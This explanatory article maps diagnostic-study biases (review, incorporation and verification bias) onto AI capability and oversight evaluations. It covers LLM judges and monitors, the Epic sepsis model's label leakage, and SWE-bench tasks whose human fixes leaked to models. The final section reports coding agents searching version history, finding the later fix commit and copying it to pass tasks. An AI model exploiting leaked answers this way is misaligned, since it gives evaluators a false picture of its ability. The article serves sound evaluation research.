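# When overseers' judgements leak into AI evaluations: incorporation and verification bias

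## How a medical test is evaluated, and how an AI evaluation compares

An evaluation of an AI system compares the system's output with a record of the right answers. That record often comes from the system's overseer, the person or system whose judgement directs, corrects or grades it. The comparison only works if the system and the source of the record reach their answers independently. If the overseer's conclusion already appears in what the system reads, or the overseer sees the system's answer before deciding what was right, the two will tend to agree for reasons unrelated to how good the system is. Epidemiologists have studied this fault in medical tests since the 1970s, under the names review bias, incorporation bias and verification bias. These terms assume the design of a diagnostic accuracy study.

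### The parts of a diagnostic study

A diagnostic accuracy study measures how well a test, called the index test, separates people who have a condition (the target condition) from people who don't. To find out who has the condition, the investigators need a second procedure that they trust more, called the reference standard or, in much of the literature, the gold standard. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, give some typical pairs. In one, the index test is a genetic test for the whooping cough bacterium, and the reference standard is growing the bacterium in culture. In another, the index test is a lung scan for blood clots, and the reference standard is an angiogram, an X-ray of the vessels after an injection of dye. Index tests are useful because the reference standard tends to be slower, more expensive or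 more invasive.

Appelboam, Reuben and colleagues (2008), in *Elbow extension test to rule out elbow fracture*, studied about as plain an index test as there is. A patient with a hurt elbow sits down and tries to straighten both arms. If the injured arm won't go as straight as the other one, the test is positive. Staff at five emergency departments in southwest England did this with 1,740 adults and children. The investigators then established who had a fracture, from X-rays or from the final diagnosis of an orthopaedic clinic. Patients who had neither got a telephone call a week or so later, a detail that will matter below. In the end there was an answer for 1,736 people:

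| | Fracture | No fracture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot fully straighten the arm (positive) | 521 | 617 | 1,138 |
| Can fully straighten the arm (negative) | 17 | 581 | 598 |
| Total | 538 | 1,198 | 1,736 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags. In the fracture column, that is 521 of 538, or 96.8%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test does not flag, here 581 of 1,198, or 48.5%. So the test misses very few fractures but raises many false alarms. According to Feinstein's *On the sensitivity, specificity, and discrimination of diagnostic tests*, the biostatistician Jacob Yerushalmy introduced both terms in 1947.

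Predictive values come from reading across the rows instead. The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct (521 of 1,138, or 45.8%), and the negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct (581 of 598, or 97.2%). A doctor interpreting a patient's result wants these values, but they depend on how common the condition is. About 31% of the elbow patients had a fracture. If only 5% had had one, with the same sensitivity and specificity, the positive predictive value would have dropped to 9%.

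Positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct, can mislead when investigators choose the mix of cases themselves. Kohn and colleagues describe a study of spinal abscess whose investigators matched 63 patients who had one with 126 who didn't. Five of the 63 and one of the 126 had the classic trio of symptoms, so the investigators reported a positive predictive value of five in six. That figure holds only where a third of similar patients have an abscess, as in the study. The same problem arises if someone tests a monitor (a system that watches another AI's behaviour for signs of trouble) on a set of transcripts built so that half are deceptive. Reporting the percentage of right answers doesn't solve the problem, because if one person in a thousand has a disease, a test that always comes back negative is 99.9% accurate.

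Many tests, and most machine-learning classifiers, return a score rather than a yes or no. Their sensitivity and specificity then depend on the threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises the scores without requiring a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* (Newman and Kohn, 2020) describes a contest in which 23 teams submitted algorithms for spotting breast cancer on microscope slides of lymph nodes. The test set had 49 slides with cancer and 80 without, which makes 3,920 pairs of one slide with cancer and one without. The best algorithm had an AUROC of 0.994, equivalent to ranking about 24 of those pairs in the wrong order. Eleven pathologists working at roughly clinical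 speed averaged 0.810, and one who spent thirty hours on the slides reached 0.966.

### Two kinds of AI evaluation

That contest was an AI evaluation with the structure of a diagnostic study. Other AI evaluations share this structure and fall into two kinds, depending on what takes the place of the index test.

In a capability evaluation, the AI system is the index test and the overseer supplies the labels, which are the recorded right answers. In a typical case, *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026), physicians established reference diagnoses for 180 case descriptions and language models worked through the same cases. Two physicians then graded every output without knowing each other's marks, and part of the grade was whether the model's diagnosis matched the reference. Evaluations differ a good deal in what they use as the right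 answer. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) mentions diagnosis codes already in patients' charts, the consensus of an expert panel, and, for free text with no single correct version, a rubric that a human or another language model fills in.

In an oversight evaluation, the judge or monitor is itself the index test. A judge here is a language model that grades another model's output, and the evaluation tests whether its grades are right. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, ran both an oversight evaluation and a capability evaluation in one study. Four language models answered medical questions, some of which lacked important information. For the capability evaluation, Afrasyab compared the models' diagnoses with the recorded ones on 330 answers to cases with complete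 information, and under an ordinary prompt 80.3% were correct.

The study's main outcome was how often the models gave a definite answer that the evidence didn't support. A small language model, GPT-5.4-nano, graded the responses, and Afrasyab tested this grader too. Three physicians read 72 responses without seeing its grades and found 66 of them possible to judge. By majority, they called six unsafe. The grader had flagged all six, for a sensitivity of 1.00, although with so few cases the confidence interval runs down to 0.61. Its specificity was 0.55, which corresponds to clearing 33 of the 60 safe responses and wrongly flagging 27. Taking its unsafe rate at face value would therefore have greatly overstated how dangerous the models were.

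Many researchers accept the verdicts of LLM judges with little checking. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 studies, and investigators had tested the judge for any kind of bias, such as a preference for whichever answer comes first, in only 13 of them.

The correspondence between the medical study and the two kinds of evaluation looks like this:

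| Part of the study | Elbow study | Capability evaluation | Oversight evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | An injured patient | A task or question | Another AI system's output |
| Target condition | A fracture | The true answer, such as the patient's disease | A fault in the output, such as unsafe advice |
| Index test | Straightening the arm | The AI system's answer | The judge's or monitor's verdict |
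| Reference standard | X-ray, clinic diagnosis or telephone call | The overseer's label | A separate verdict, often from human experts |

Blinding is harder in some AI evaluations than in medicine. A radiologist can read an X-ray without knowing how far the patient could move their arm, but someone grading a free-text answer has to read the answer. That grader can't be blinded in the medical sense, so evaluators can at best settle the right answer, or the rubric, before anybody sees an output. Blinding is easier in oversight evaluations. The physicians in Afrasyab's study had to read the response, but they didn't need to see the judge's verdict on it.

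In both kinds of evaluation, measured sensitivity is a rate of agreement with the reference standard. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) makes this explicit for labels that a language model wrote. Its "estimated sensitivity" is the share of cases labelled positive that the model under test also classifies as positive, and it calculates best and worst cases by assuming that the model and the labels agree as much, or as little, as possible.

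Measured sensitivity can depend on whether the model and the labeller make the same errors. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 100 of 1,000 cases are truly positive, and the labeller and the model each miss ten of them and make no other mistakes. The model's true sensitivity is 90%. If both miss the same ten, its measured sensitivity is 100% (90 out of 90). If they miss different tens, it is 89% (80 out of 90). The model and the labels are equally accurate in both cases, so the difference comes only from whether their errors coincide. Errors coincide more often when one side has influenced the other.

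### Four ways to lose independence

David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein drew attention to these problems in a 1978 paper on bias in diagnostic test research. They observed that some studies had too narrow a range of patients, and that others gave no assurance that the diagnosis had been made independently of the test. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) describes one of their cases, a comparison of Doppler ultrasound with venography (an X-ray of the veins). Nothing in the report indicated that anyone had read the venograms without knowing the ultrasound results.

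Kohn and colleagues later sorted the known biases into five categories. Spectrum bias comes from an unrepresentative range of patients. Imperfect gold standard bias comes from errors in the reference standard, as in the example of the ten missed cases. The other three (incorporation bias, partial verification bias and differential verification bias) involve a loss of independence. So does review bias, which Kohn and colleagues include under incorporation bias. Together, these biases cover four ways an AI evaluation can go wrong.

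The overseer's judgement can enter the model's input. A model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may read a chart in which a doctor has already ordered the blood cultures that doctors order when they suspect sepsis. This is input leakage, and the closest epidemiological term is review bias, in which the person reading one test already knows the result of the other. The Catalog of Bias entry *Review biases* gives the example of a study of how well doctors diagnose ankle fractures by physical examination, where the doctors shouldn't know the X-ray result. The match is imperfect because an order for a blood culture is a sign of suspicion, not the result of a reference standard. The same entry describes a milder, related bias called clinical review bias, which arises when the reader has ordinary clinical information. It recommends giving the reader whatever information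 would be available in practice, which is hard to determine for AI systems.

Incorporation bias occurs when the output of the system being evaluated becomes part of the label used to judge it. Newman and Kohn give the example of blood tests for acute pancreatitis. Under a common definition, a patient has the disease if two of three features are present, and one of the three is a high result on those same blood tests. *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (2026), a paper on software that compares clinical notes with the structured tables in a patient's record, provides an AI counterpart in its instructions to reviewers. Clinicians see the model's prediction, the reference answer and an AI evaluator's reasoning about the two, and then mark the evaluator's assessment correct or incorrect. If those marks were used to calculate the evaluator's accuracy, the result would partly reflect how persuasive its reasoning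 was.

The output can also determine whether anyone checks a case at all, which epidemiologists call partial verification bias. If a company's staff read only the conversations that a monitor flags, they learn how many flags were wrong but not what the monitor missed. Afrasyab had a similar problem. Two earlier sets of responses for the physicians, chosen based on the judge's labels, contained too few unsafe answers to estimate the judge's sensitivity. The set of 72 came from a new selection that did not use those labels.

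The output can also decide how a case is checked, which is called differential verification bias. In the elbow study, the protocol sent adults who could straighten the arm home with the telephone call instead of an X-ray. An X-ray would probably show a tiny fracture that heals by itself, but a telephone call probably would not. A patient with such a fracture would be recorded as having a fracture if they couldn't straighten the arm and as having a healthy elbow if they could, so the test would look right either way. The same could happen with a code-checking monitor if flagged programs went to a security expert while unflagged ones only had to pass some automated tests.

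Writers disagree about the names. *Accuracy of musculoskeletal imaging for the diagnosis of polymyalgia rheumatica*, a systematic review of scans for an inflammatory disease, reserves "incorporation bias" for cases where the scan informs the diagnosis, and "diagnostic review bias" for cases where doctors made or verified the diagnosis knowing the scan result. Pavlou and colleagues use "diagnostic review bias" the same way, but Catalog of Bias uses it for the reverse situation, in which the reader of the index test knows the reference result. With AI systems, the direction matters more than the label because the remedies are opposite. Evaluators guard against input leakage by hiding the overseer's conclusion from the system, and against incorporation bias by hiding the system's answer from the overseer. It is therefore better not to call input leakage "incorporation bias".

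### Benchmark contamination

AI researchers already worry about a different leak, called benchmark contamination, in which the answers to a test get into a model's training data, so the model can reproduce them without working anything out. This leak happens before the evaluation begins, and the obvious remedy is to use new questions written after the training data was collected.

New questions don't help with the four faults above. A thousand fresh charts, from patients no model has encountered, would still contain the doctors' orders. A score inflated by contamination should fall on fresh cases, but one that rests on input leakage should hold up on fresh cases from the same hospital and fall only where no doctor yet suspects anything. Clinicians who see an AI's answer before they write the label can drift towards it whether or not the case was online. Verification bias doesn't require a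 system that learns. The elbow test has no training data, yet the telephone calls could still make it look more accurate than it is.

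## Clinicians' judgements in the inputs of a sepsis prediction model

Sepsis contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague and doctors miss cases, so many hospitals run software that scans patients' records and raises an alert when the risk looks high. One of the most widely used is the Epic Sepsis Model. Its maker, Epic Systems, also makes the electronic record software that serves 54% of American patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The model is the clearest measured case of input leakage, because a research team went through its predictions and discarded those made after a doctor had started to act.

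### What the model reads

Epic built the original model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Its inputs come from the patient's electronic record. They include antibiotics, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024).

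The model is a penalised logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a weight that is the same for every patient, adds up the products and converts the sum into a score from 0 to 100. (The penalty keeps the weights small, so that the model doesn't fit noise in its training data.) If an antibiotic order has a positive weight, it adds the same amount to the sum for a patient with a high fever as for one whose vital signs are normal.

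Suppose a doctor is worried by how confused a patient seems and orders a blood culture and an antibiotic. The confusion may not be recorded in a form the model can use, but the antibiotic order is. The model's score goes up at the next update, which may trigger an alert to the doctor who placed the order.

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, distinguish a test order from its result. A non-routine order is "clinician-initiated" data, since it exists only because somebody decided to make it, while the result is a fact about the patient's body. The order can be more informative than the result. They cite a finding that patients with an abnormal white blood cell count were, on average, more likely to be alive three years later than patients with a normal count from a test at an unusual hour. They add that this could confuse a doctor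 who orders a test for a dangerous condition and rules the condition out after a normal result, because the model still rates the patient as high-risk based on the order.

A model's inputs can reveal that a clinician ordered a test even when they don't include the order itself. A lactate level, which doctors use to judge how severe a suspected sepsis is, appears in the record only if someone ordered the blood test, so even a flag for "no value recorded" reflects what the staff were worried about. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026) included such flags in their own models and warned that the flags may encode a particular hospital's habits.

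### The 2021 validation

An ordinary evaluation gave the first sign of trouble with Epic's sepsis model. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of them with sepsis. They used only scores from before the onset of sepsis and found an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

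At the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays. It caught 843 of the sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709, or 67%. Only 183 of the 843 patients had not received timely antibiotics. Doctors were already treating the other 660, nearly four in five, promptly. An AUROC gives the model full credit for both groups.

Karandeep Singh, one of the investigators, didn't think Epic had made an error. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he attributed the gap to different definitions of when sepsis begins. Epic had relied on billing codes, and a hospital bills for sepsis only if someone there has recognised it. Singh said Epic had built the model to predict sepsis when clinicians recognised it. An antibiotic order is an excellent predictor for a model with that target.

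### Stopping the clock at the first order

Kamran and colleagues then asked how well the model performs before anyone has recognised the disease. Nobody records when a doctor starts to suspect sepsis, so they used the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture as a sign of suspicion (a recognition proxy).

The data covered 77,582 adult hospitalizations at Michigan from October 2018 to December 2020. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 of them (4.9%), by a definition that combined two official sets of criteria. In 3,193 of the sepsis stays (84.8%), at least one of the four orders came before the patient met the criteria. The lactate test was most often the first. In those 3,193 stays, an evaluation that uses scores up to the time the patient meets the criteria, as the 2021 evaluation did, therefore lets in scores from after a doctor had acted.

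The model produced a new score every 20 minutes. For each stay, the investigators took the highest score within a given window, on the reasoning that an alert goes off the first time a score crosses the threshold. They did this for three windows:

| Scores counted | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
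| Also before the first of the four orders | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The predictive values and sensitivities are for the alert threshold of 6. The 0.87 is of no clinical interest because it includes scores from after the patient had sepsis, and Kamran and colleagues offer it only as an upper bound. The 0.62 agrees with the 2021 result, as expected, since the hospital is the same and the periods overlap. The new finding is in the last row, where the positive predictive value is 5%. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of all stays, so a ward that picked patients at random would have done about as well as one that followed the alerts.

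Some press accounts misreported the AUROCs as rates of correct identification. Becker's Hospital Review, for example, wrote in 2024 that the model correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time. But even when every score up to discharge was counted, the model flagged only 79% of the sepsis stays, and 84% of its alerts were false.

The drop in AUROC depended on the type of order used as the cut-off. When the investigators cut off the scores at the first order for fluids, the AUROC fell only from 0.62 to 0.61, but at the first blood culture order it fell to 0.53. When they grouped the orders, it was 0.55 before the first treatment (antibiotics or fluids) and 0.49 before the first diagnostic test (lactate or blood culture). Doctors tend to order blood cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis, so the model may have been picking up their suspicion. But diagnostic orders also tend to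 come earlier than treatments, so cutting off the scores at a diagnostic order leaves out more of the patient's decline. Kamran and colleagues mention both explanations, and the AUROCs alone can't distinguish between them.

The antibiotic order is also an inexact proxy for when clinicians first suspected sepsis. A quarter of the orders came more than eleven hours before the patient met the sepsis criteria, and some of those may have been unrelated to sepsis, such as routine antibiotics before an operation. In such cases the cut-off discards hours of scores from before anyone suspected sepsis. The cut-off can also keep scores from after suspicion began, if a doctor worries for an hour and has the nurses take vital signs more often before ordering antibiotics.

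Kamran and colleagues call this "label leakage". Jenna Wiens, who led the work, was more cautious in the University of Michigan press release, saying she suspected that some of the data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis".

### How a score can fall below chance

An AUROC of 0.47 is odd because a useless model should get 0.5, and a lower value seems to mean that patients with sepsis got lower scores than everyone else. The scoring rule probably explains this. It used each patient's highest score, which tends to be higher when there are more scores to choose from, and patients with sepsis had fewer scores that counted.

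Suppose the scores are noise, drawn independently from the same distribution. A stay with sepsis has *m* scores in its window and a stay without sepsis has *n*. Each of the *m* + *n* scores is equally likely to be the largest, so the largest belongs to the sepsis stay with probability *m*/(*m* + *n*), which is the AUROC. If the windows are equally long, the AUROC is 0.5. If the sepsis stay has 5 scores and the other has 20, it is 0.2, solely because the windows differ in length.

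The imbalance at Michigan was large. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours, enough time for about 15 scores, and the first order usually came sooner. The median stay without sepsis lasted 86 hours, enough time for about 258 scores. A patient's scores change little from one update to the next, so the real distortion is much smaller than the formula would give, but in the same direction.

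This assumes that the investigators followed patients without sepsis to discharge in every window. The published percentages suggest that they did. Sensitivity and positive predictive value imply roughly 15,600 false alarms in the first window, 16,500 in the second and 14,300 in the third, and rounding alone could account for the differences. If follow-up of patients without sepsis had also stopped at the first order, the number of false alarms should have dropped a lot.

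Do and colleagues measured the distortion in other models, using 40,132 intensive care admissions in Berlin. They paired each patient without sepsis with one who developed it and ended both records the same number of hours after admission. This raised the AUROC for patients' highest scores by 0.08 in Berlin, and by 0.04 on the American data they had used for training and testing. They consider such matching strictly necessary when an evaluation uses highest scores. A correction of that size would put the Epic model's AUROC before the first order between 0.51 and 0.55. That's still poor, but it means the 0.47 isn't evidence that patients with high scores were less likely to develop sepsis.

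### How much of the drop is leakage?

Prediction is also harder in the early window because the patient is less ill and the record is thinner. Sepsis patients had a median of 22 lab and medication orders on file at the time of the first order, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. Even a model that ignores what doctors do might perform worse under those conditions.

Kamran and colleagues tried to separate these effects in two ways. In one, they divided the sepsis stays into five groups by the number of orders on file when treatment began. In all five groups, the model did worse on predictions made before the first order than on those made before the sepsis criteria were met, but the gap was smaller in groups with more orders. This analysis is of limited help because the later window contains more data than the earlier one, even in the group with the fullest records.

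The other check is more informative. They trained a simple baseline model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. They then put it through the same evaluation:

| | Before sepsis criteria | Before the first order | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Sepsis Model | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Baseline model without orders | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.09 |

The baseline model never used orders, so its drop of 0.09 is a rough estimate of the effect of earlier, sparser data and shorter windows. That leaves 0.06 of the Epic model's drop to attribute to its reliance on clinicians' actions. This estimate is crude because the two models differ in other ways and differences in AUROC don't divide neatly into causes. If the nursing scores themselves reflect a nurse's worry, the baseline model also has some leakage and 0.06 is too low.

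The leakage is probably real, but it accounts for less of the drop than the headline figures suggest. Kamran and colleagues correctly conclude that most of the model's ability to discriminate in a standard evaluation came from predictions made after clinicians had recognised sepsis. That timing doesn't show that clinicians' orders caused most of the drop, which Kamran and colleagues attribute to a combination of treatment indicators and limited early data.

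The table also has a result, unrelated to timing, that reflects poorly on the Epic model. For predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria, a plain regression with no orders among its inputs scored within 0.02 of the Epic model, a commercial product in use at hundreds of hospitals.

### What doctors' actions predict on their own

The most direct test would be to retrain the Epic model without the orders and see how well it still performs, but the model is proprietary. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues had taken the opposite approach to the general question. They trained models almost entirely on what hospitals did to patients and measured how well those models performed.

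The data came from 42,896,026 hospitalizations of more than a day, at 973 American hospitals between 2013 and 2018. The models' inputs were the patient's demographic details, some facts about the admission (such as whether it was an emergency), and the hospital's charges for the first calendar day. A charge shows that the hospital gave a dose of heparin or ran a troponin test, which detects heart damage, but not what the test found. The database had no lab results, vital signs or doctors' notes.

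The comparison is with published models that had used full electronic records, including all of those things:

| Outcome | AUROC, charges and administrative data | AUROC, full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long stay (about a week or more) | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Measured from 0.5, the models without any physiology scored between 78% and 89% as high as the full-record models, even though their data could cover much less time. For a patient who arrived at 11:30 at night, they had half an hour of charges, while the full-record models had 24 hours of data for every patient.

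The comparison is imperfect because the full-record results came from different patients, at two hospitals, and didn't include sepsis as an outcome. Charges also reflect more than a doctor's suspicions. A ventilator charge, for example, records something anyone at the bedside could see. And the demographic and admission details, without any charges, already accounted for most of the performance. The study shows that a model can get a high score without data on the patient's body beyond age and sex, but it doesn't show that the full-record models got their scores that way.

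Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues therefore propose their results as a minimum standard. Anyone who says a model can guide decisions about individual patients should first show that it beats one trained on charges. They think a model that only mirrors clinicians could still help a hospital plan staffing and beds, so whether leakage matters depends on how the score is used.

### Epic's reply

Epic responded to the 2024 study by pointing to patient outcomes. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organizations had studied the same model in clinical use, with different workflows, and found that patients had 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis and received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner, without more antibiotic use overall. Epic (2021) had already publicised an independent study in which its warning system led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes.

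The mortality figure is weak evidence. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) traces a 44% reduction to a study that compared patients before and after a hospital introduced the alert and identified sepsis from billing codes. A hospital running a sepsis campaign is likely to look harder for sepsis and diagnose milder cases. Patients with milder cases die less often, so the mortality rate could fall even if the alerts did nothing. The findings on speed of treatment conflict, because Kamran and colleagues cite another study of the model that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

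Even if the benefits are real, they don't contradict the finding of leakage. Suppose a nurse sends off a lactate test and nobody follows it up for an hour. An alert that only reacts to the test could still get the antibiotic to the patient sooner, by reminding staff of a suspicion that one of them already had. Hospitals might well want such a reminder, but they bought the model as an early warning.

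### The updated model

Epic had by then rebuilt the model. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* (2022) reported, based on company documents, that Epic was reducing the model's reliance on antibiotic orders, adopting a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset, and advising hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it. The new version, from 2022, combines many small decision trees instead of using one weighted sum. Dutta and colleagues list its inputs, which still include medication administration and procedures alongside vital signs and lab values, so the model still uses some information about what doctors do.

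Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested this version on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, 7,401 of them with sepsis. All four had trained it on local data. The investigators calculated the AUROC twice, first with scores up to the time when a patient met the sepsis definition, and then with scores up to the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, if that came earlier:

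| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before the first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Median stay without sepsis, in days | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Moving the cut-off lowered performance by between 0.01 and 0.03. Among the cases that the model caught, the median time from warning to first order ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan. False alarms remained a problem. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

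Epic now cites this study in its defence. In Anuja Vaidya's TechTarget article on a critical meta-analysis, a company spokesperson responded that most of the studies analysed were of first-generation models, and that researchers had independently validated the current sepsis model at four health systems.

The difference between the 0.47 and the 0.80 from Michigan can't be credited to cleaner inputs alone, because the two studies had very different patients. Kamran and colleagues included only admitted patients, and the median stay for those without sepsis was 86 hours. The 2026 study also included everyone who came through the emergency department. Someone who goes home after five hours with a minor injury is easy to rank below someone with sepsis, and such a short stay leaves little time for a stray high score. The AUROC was highest at the two systems where the median stay without sepsis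 was about five hours. The 2026 study also left out patients who met the sepsis definition in their first hour without a blood count, because the model gives no usable score that early. This exclusion removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

Two other evaluations of the updated model suggest how much the choice of patients and scoring rule can matter. Dutta and colleagues ran the model without alerting doctors on 198,494 encounters in a Massachusetts hospital system. Its AUROC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested a version without local training at another group of hospitals in the Boston area. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used the highest score from each stay, but 0.62 when they went through each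 stay hour by hour and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours.

Dutta and colleagues also repeated the evaluation before a recognition proxy and report no significant loss, which sounds like a second confirmation. For the main definition of sepsis, it's hardly a test. That definition, known as Sepsis-3, requires that doctors suspected an infection, and their orders for cultures and antibiotics serve as the evidence of suspicion. The study dated the onset of sepsis from the earliest qualifying culture or antibiotic, so the ordinary window already ended at about the point where the stricter one would have. (A label that depends on treatment decisions raises problems of its own, and the 2026 study of four health systems used the same definition.)

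The cut-off at the first lactate test did test for leakage, and the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Leakage could explain the drop, but so could a change in which patients were included. The area under the precision-recall curve, which tends to rise with the share of true cases, increased from 0.24 to 0.38 at the same time. That would make sense if the analysis had dropped patients who never had a lactate test, leaving a sicker group in which sepsis is harder to pick out. In the four-system study, which kept patients without a lactate order, the same cut-off lowered the AUROC by at most 0.02.

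The best evidence about the redesign is a comparison within that four-system study. The old model kept running in the background at every site, so Wong and colleagues could score both versions on the same patients, with the same definition and cut-offs. Before the sepsis criteria, the old model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for the new one. Before the first order, the new model still performed moderately well and the old one did not, so the method doesn't make every model perform poorly at that stage. Epic changed the inputs, the type of model, the target and the training data all at once, so the comparison can't show which change made the difference.

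## Coding tasks that contain the fix and medical cases that contain the diagnosis

A sepsis model receives the doctor's conclusion only indirectly, through an order for a blood culture or an antibiotic, but several well-known tests of general AI systems have leaked the conclusion itself. Coding agents (language models that can run commands and edit files) have found and copied the human fix for the bug they were working on. Diagnostic software has had access to the published case report of the patient it was diagnosing.

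### What goes into a SWE-bench task

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair real software. It contains 2,294 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 open-source Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. A human developer had already resolved each issue by submitting a change (a pull request), along with tests to check it. Researchers often use a smaller version, either Lite, which has 300 tasks, or Verified, which has 500 tasks that software engineers screened for clear descriptions and fair tests.

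OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix. The model must write a code change that passes two sets of hidden tests. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the issue is resolved, while those in the second check that the rest of the software still works. The developer who wrote the original fix is therefore the overseer, and the tests are the reference standard.

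The developer's fix can reach the model in several ways. The person who reported the bug may have included a solution in the report, or another user may have posted one in the comments. Git, the tool programmers use to store a project's code, also records each change as a commit. If a benchmark's makers copy the full history, it includes the later commit that fixed the bug. An agent with internet access can also download the project's current version, which contains the fix.

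### The 2024 audit

In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) checked 251 passing patches from SWE-agent running on GPT-4, the combination that led the public ranking at the time. They compared each patch with the human fix and read the issue behind it. In 82 cases (32.67%), the issue or its comments stated the solution. One issue about SymPy, a mathematics library, contained the exact code the agent needed.

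Another 78 patches (31.08%) were wrong, incomplete or in the wrong place, and passed because the tests were too weak to catch them. Those successes were undeserved too, but leakage had nothing to do with them. The audit's corrected scores remove both groups at once. Its counts allow the two causes to be separated:

| | Credited | After removing leaked fixes | After also removing weak-test passes |
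|---|---|---|---|
| Lite (300 tasks) | 54 (18.0%) | 36 (12.0%) | 28 (9.33%) |
| Verified (500 tasks) | 112 (22.4%) | 75 (15.0%) | 50 (10.0%) |

So leaks account for about two thirds of the correction on Lite and three fifths on Verified. For the full benchmark, Aleithan and colleagues give two corrected scores, 3.97% and 5.49%, both down from 12.47%. They seem to differ because they start from different counts of the agent's successes. The ranking listed 286, but only 251 could be confirmed from logs. Subtracting the 160 faulty patches from 286 leaves 126, or 5.49% of the 2,294 tasks, and subtracting them from 251 leaves 91, or 3.97%.

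The count of leaks may be too high. Aleithan and colleagues write that the comments are part of the model's input, but OpenAI describes a model that gets only the original issue text. A model run that way would not see a fix in the comments, so the fix would not be a leak.

A bigger problem is that removing all 82 successes assumes the agent would have failed every one of those tasks without the leak, when it might have solved some of them anyway. Aleithan and colleagues also built a new benchmark from issues that users filed after the models' training data ended and that contained no solutions. The same agent solved 0.55% of it. This result doesn't isolate the effect of the leaks, because the new tasks also differed from the old ones in age and perhaps in difficulty.

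### Fixes left in the version history

Some agents go looking for leaks. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked on a Verified task from Django, a web framework. The agent searched the project's history and found a later commit that fixed the problem. It noted that the fix was not yet in its copy of the code, then wrote an identical patch, including the explanatory comments.

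Deleting the later commits and rerunning the agents measures the effect better than counting leaks. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) did this for SWE-bench Multilingual, where the task setup code had removed later commits from Python projects but not from those in other languages. On the same 300 tasks, none of eight models scored higher after the cleanup. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 percentage points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0.

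Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, found the same leak in the public version of SWE-Bench Pro, where it had raised scores by up to 6.9 points. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026 as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified because Verified was contaminated. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could recite human fixes or details of the task descriptions from memory. SWE-Bench Pro suffered less from contamination but had input leakage.

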